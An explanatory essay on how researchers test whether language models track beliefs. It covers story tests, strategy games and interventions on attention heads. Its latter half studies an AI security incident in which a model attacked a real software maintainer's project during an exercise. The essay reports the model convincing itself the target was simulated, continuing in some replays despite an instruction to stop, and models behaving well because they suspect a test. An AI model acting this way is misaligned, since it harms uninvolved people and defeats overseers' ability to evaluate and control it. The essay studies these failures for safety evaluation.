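In 2025, Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in varying combinations. On stories chosen to be difficult for models, GPT-4o was right 9 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. But selecting stories that models tend to fail will produce failures whether or not the models track beliefs. Knowing how often people fail the same stories would be more informative, since adults also make mistakes on some altered versions of the classic tests.

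A model may also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Perhaps GPT-3.5 could track beliefs but did not infer that people can see through the plastic. If a belief-tracking model would fail the item half the time for this reason, a failure favours text-matching by a factor of 1.6 instead of 5.3.

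Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, note that excuses of this kind need independent support, for people as well as for models. In this case, researchers could ask the model directly what someone looking at a transparent bag of popcorn would see. If it answers correctly but still gets the character's belief wrong, ignorance about transparency is no longer a good excuse.

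The text-matching hypothesis must be constrained in the same way, because a critic could otherwise explain away any pass by supposing that the training text contained something similar. Researchers can check this when developers publish the training text. If they searched it and found neither the standard story nor a close paraphrase, a text-matching model might pass only half the time, which would raise the ratio for a pass from 1.1 to 1.8.

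Searching the training text with software that looks for matching strings of words can miss paraphrases. Nor can a search ever show that a model has not learned the general pattern of false-belief stories, since that pattern is common in human writing. Another method is to compare the model's performance on problems that were in the training text with its performance on similar problems that were not. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems missing from its training data.

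### Games instead of stories

Tasks that don't resemble stories can also reduce the influence of familiar text. Sohail and colleagues had 251 people and 2,099 model "agents" play simple games against a computer. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while the computer, as employer, decides whether to inspect. The computer adapts to what the player seems to expect, so players earn more by anticipating it. The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z for the models because models are biased towards some of the usual names. Although a model may have read a lot about the rules of such games, the moves in each new match weren't in its training text.

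GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players in the employee game. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5 to GPT-5's 26.6, but its average rose to 27.8 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. This shows what GPT-4.1 can do when told to consider its opponent, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

Payoffs alone are a doubtful measure of mindreading. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although it predicted the employer's choices less accurately than chance. Across the groups, players who switched choices more often tended to earn more. A model could therefore earn more by switching more often, without understanding its opponent any better.

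For this reason, Sohail and colleagues also compared rival accounts of how each group played. In the first, the player learned only which choices brought rewards. The second added beliefs about what the employer would do, and the third added beliefs about how the employer would respond to the player. They scored each account by how well it predicted choices left out of the fitting, which serves the same purpose as Akaike's criterion. The third account best predicted the human players' choices. They also report clear signs of mentalising in the language models, which varied with the developer and the model's size. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent and did better than the human players.

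Familiarity with similar stories explains these results less easily than it explains a pass on a Sally-Anne item. But as in the chimpanzee case, the account that best predicts choices may not accurately describe the process behind them. The 2,099 agents were also repeated runs of a few models, so the large sample makes the estimates for those models more precise but provides little evidence about other models.

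Following Sober's two-task test, researchers could also check whether language models that succeed in stories tend to succeed in games. The obvious problem is that a model's size can affect both results. Suppose that half the models in a sample are small and pass each task 20 per cent of the time, while the other half are large and pass each 80 per cent of the time. Even if the tasks have nothing else in common, 34 per cent of models will pass both, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the results were independent. Researchers would therefore have to compare models of similar size and add a third task that is equally demanding but involves no other mind.

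### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also look for the common cause inside the network, which nobody could do with the chimpanzees. They can train a second program, called a probe, to read a fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether Sally has seen the move. But even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

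To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether the answer changes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This model has 1,920 attention heads, which bring information from earlier parts of a text to the word the model is processing. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, she sees it move. The researchers recorded each head's output on one story, substituted it for the same head's output on the other, and measured how far the answer shifted.

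They wanted to distinguish three explanations of how models pass such tests: memorised stories, a mechanism specific to beliefs, and a general mechanism that also works on things other than beliefs. So they ran the same experiment with two tasks that involve no belief. In one, somebody photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck is in the photograph. In the other, a program written in Python either makes a separate copy of a list or only gives the same list a second name. If the program then changes the original list, the copy is out of date, like Alice's belief about the truck.

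Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The heads' effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.87 with their effects in the code task. Sahin and colleagues then selected 22 of these heads and pushed their activity in the direction that distinguishes an outdated photograph from an accurate one. This changed the model's answers about beliefs as much as a push estimated from the belief stories did. A push estimated from the code task had about three-quarters of that effect. When the researchers swapped the pushes among the 22 heads, so that they were applied to the wrong ones, the effects almost disappeared.

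Later attention heads then retrieve the answer. When the researchers altered the signal that Alice's information was out of date, these heads attended more to the other location, and the model's top answer shifted to match.

This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model only recalls familiar stories, since we would have little reason to expect such recall to use the same heads as a question about Python. It is also evidence against a mechanism wholly specific to beliefs. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this to show that we have machinery specialised for minds. Sahin and colleagues found nothing comparable in the model, though they accept that it may exist elsewhere in the network.

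The experiment also avoids part of the logical problem, because the researchers could alter the model's internal state without changing the text. When they did, the answer changed, so the answer depends partly on that intermediate state.

It is less clear that this state is about a belief. It seems to register that a record no longer matches the world, whether the record is Alice's belief, a photograph or a copied list. Like the concept of detection that Andrews proposed for chimpanzees, it may be general without being about mental states. But Andrews could only propose the concept, whereas Sahin and colleagues have evidence of a general mechanism. Someone who says the model tracks Alice's belief and someone who says it tracks outdated records might agree about every result in the study. They would disagree about whether tracking a belief requires anything that tracking a photograph doesn't.

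The stories followed only three templates, and each involved a single change. A model could pass them with an abstract template that would fail if Alice received several conflicting messages, or if the question were about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Sahin and colleagues also tested only two models, neither among the largest.

### The July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times to test how well models could solve it. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. No harm resulted. The model had described its targets as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them.

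Mythos 5 acted against a real maintainer. One reading is that it did so only because it believed the maintainer was part of the test, and the other is that it would have done so even if it had believed the maintainer was real. Showing that it believed the maintainer was part of the test would not establish the first reading, because a model could believe that and also be willing to act against a real target.

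Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate these readings by replaying the incident. When a task outgrows the text a model can process at once, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a decisive step and replaced wording that described the maintainer as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Another program made up the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

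If Mythos 5 had acted only because it took the target to be part of the test, it should have stopped more often as the clarifications accumulated. It didn't, and with all 16 in place it still continued in all 25 replays, counting those in which it only prepared further action. If the true rate of continuing had fallen to 90 per cent, the probability of seeing 25 out of 25 would have been only 0.07.

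Suppose the probability that the attack rate would stay level was 0.1 if the model was acting on a mistake, and 0.8 if it would have acted anyway. The replays favour the second reading by a factor of 8. But this assumes that the clarifications would have corrected the mistake while the model was working. If there was an even chance that the model would ignore them, the probability of a level attack rate on the first reading rises to about 0.5, and the factor drops to 1.6.

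The researchers therefore also stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer. After about four clarifications on average, it was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So the model had the information in some form. But these answers, like a probe, can show that information is available without showing whether it guides the model's actions, and in this case it apparently didn't. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, also continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm someone. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and it largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

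Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a third reading, motivated reasoning. On this view, Mythos 5 tended towards whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so its presence is about equally probable whether the maintainer is real or simulated. Mythos 5 also argued that the project suited the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Given that search, the match is not evidence about who runs the project.

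A model's training could also produce one-sided errors without motivated reasoning. If almost all the targets it met in training were simulated, it might reasonably start with high odds that this one was too, and might then interpret weak evidence accordingly. But this doesn't explain, as motivated reasoning would, why Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it went on with the task, when the evidence did not support that conclusion. The researchers had no details of how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence about the cause as fairly indirect.

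The replay result therefore favours readings on which evidence that the target was real had little influence on what the model did. Two such readings are motivated reasoning and willingness to act whether or not the target was real. Both predict that the model might act against a real party in a similar situation, but they differ in what an overseer would see. A model that knowingly attacked a stranger might say so in its written reasoning, while one that first persuaded itself that the stranger was simulated would leave a record that looks innocent.

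When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. It seems to have given more weight to being told to stop than to evidence that the target was a real person. This result counts against the most extreme version of the second reading, in which nothing would have restrained the model, though three violations of a plain instruction are still concerning.

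All these replays began at the same point in one incident, after the model had settled on its plan. To find out how general the behaviour was, AISI built 100 other simulated scenarios in which a model had a difficult task and might get around the difficulty by attacking an unrelated party. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 5 in 1 per cent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly cited the limits of its task or the harm an attack would do. If these stated reasons are accurate, we should expect Mythos 5 to attack more often when the obstacles are smaller.

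### Models that suspect a test

The replays and scenarios were simulations, so a model that thought its target was simulated was sometimes right. This could make models look worse than they are, since a model might do things in an obvious fiction that it would never do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of the scenario runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret. AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the replays for the same reason. Mythos 5 said its results were fabricated in fewer than 10 per cent of runs.

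Suspicion can also make a model look better than it is, if the model realises that someone is testing its conduct and behaves well for that reason. Mythos 5 considered whether its conduct was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less, so their improvement could come from better training or from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When Anthropic analysed separate incidents of its own, it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, and suggested that changes in training were the cause.

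Some invented numbers show how a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence. Suppose an unsafe model attacks in 60 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does, while a safe model never attacks.

| How often the unsafe model suspects a test | Probability that it behaves well in one run | Likelihood ratio for "safe" after one good run |
|---|---|---|
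| 2 per cent | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 90 per cent | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Always | 1 | 1 |

Many good runs can still be strong evidence if the model doesn't suspect a test in every run. An unsafe model that suspected a test in 90 per cent of runs would attack in about 18 of 300, but Opus 5.5 tried to complete an attack in none of its 300. Suspicion could explain that record only if the model suspected a test almost every time, perhaps often without writing it down. This is possible, because researchers can count only the suspicions that a model puts into words. If a model always recognises a test, we can't learn from any number of good runs how it would behave if it didn't.

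Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was not. OpenAI has also reported that models suggested they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where they were doing real work. The remark is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave differently outside a test. A more direct check would be to find the internal state that carries a model's suspicion and alter it, as Sahin and colleagues altered the signal for outdated records. The intervention could disturb other things too, so researchers would need a control like the misdirected pushes in that study.

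### Precaution while the evidence is balanced

AISI took precautions before the replays. In August it said that it could not yet be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, and that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. But it added that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. By then it had contained the incident, and it later strengthened the security of its tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

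The earlier rule for errors that aren't equally bad shows why this was reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a model would knowingly act against a real party, and the evidence so far is balanced, so the probability stays at 0.1. If an attack would be 50 times as bad as needlessly isolating the model from the internet, isolation is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1 in 51, or about 0.02. So the person should isolate the model while still thinking that it probably wouldn't attack.

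Letting the stakes raise the probability as well can lead to the wrong decision later, even if the initial decision to isolate the model is the same. Suppose better tests favour the model's innocence by a factor of 8. Someone who had kept the probability at 0.1 would lower it to about 0.014, which is below the threshold, and could lift the restriction. Someone who had raised it to 0.6 because an attack would be so serious would lower it to about 0.16 and keep the restriction, because they had counted the seriousness of an attack twice.
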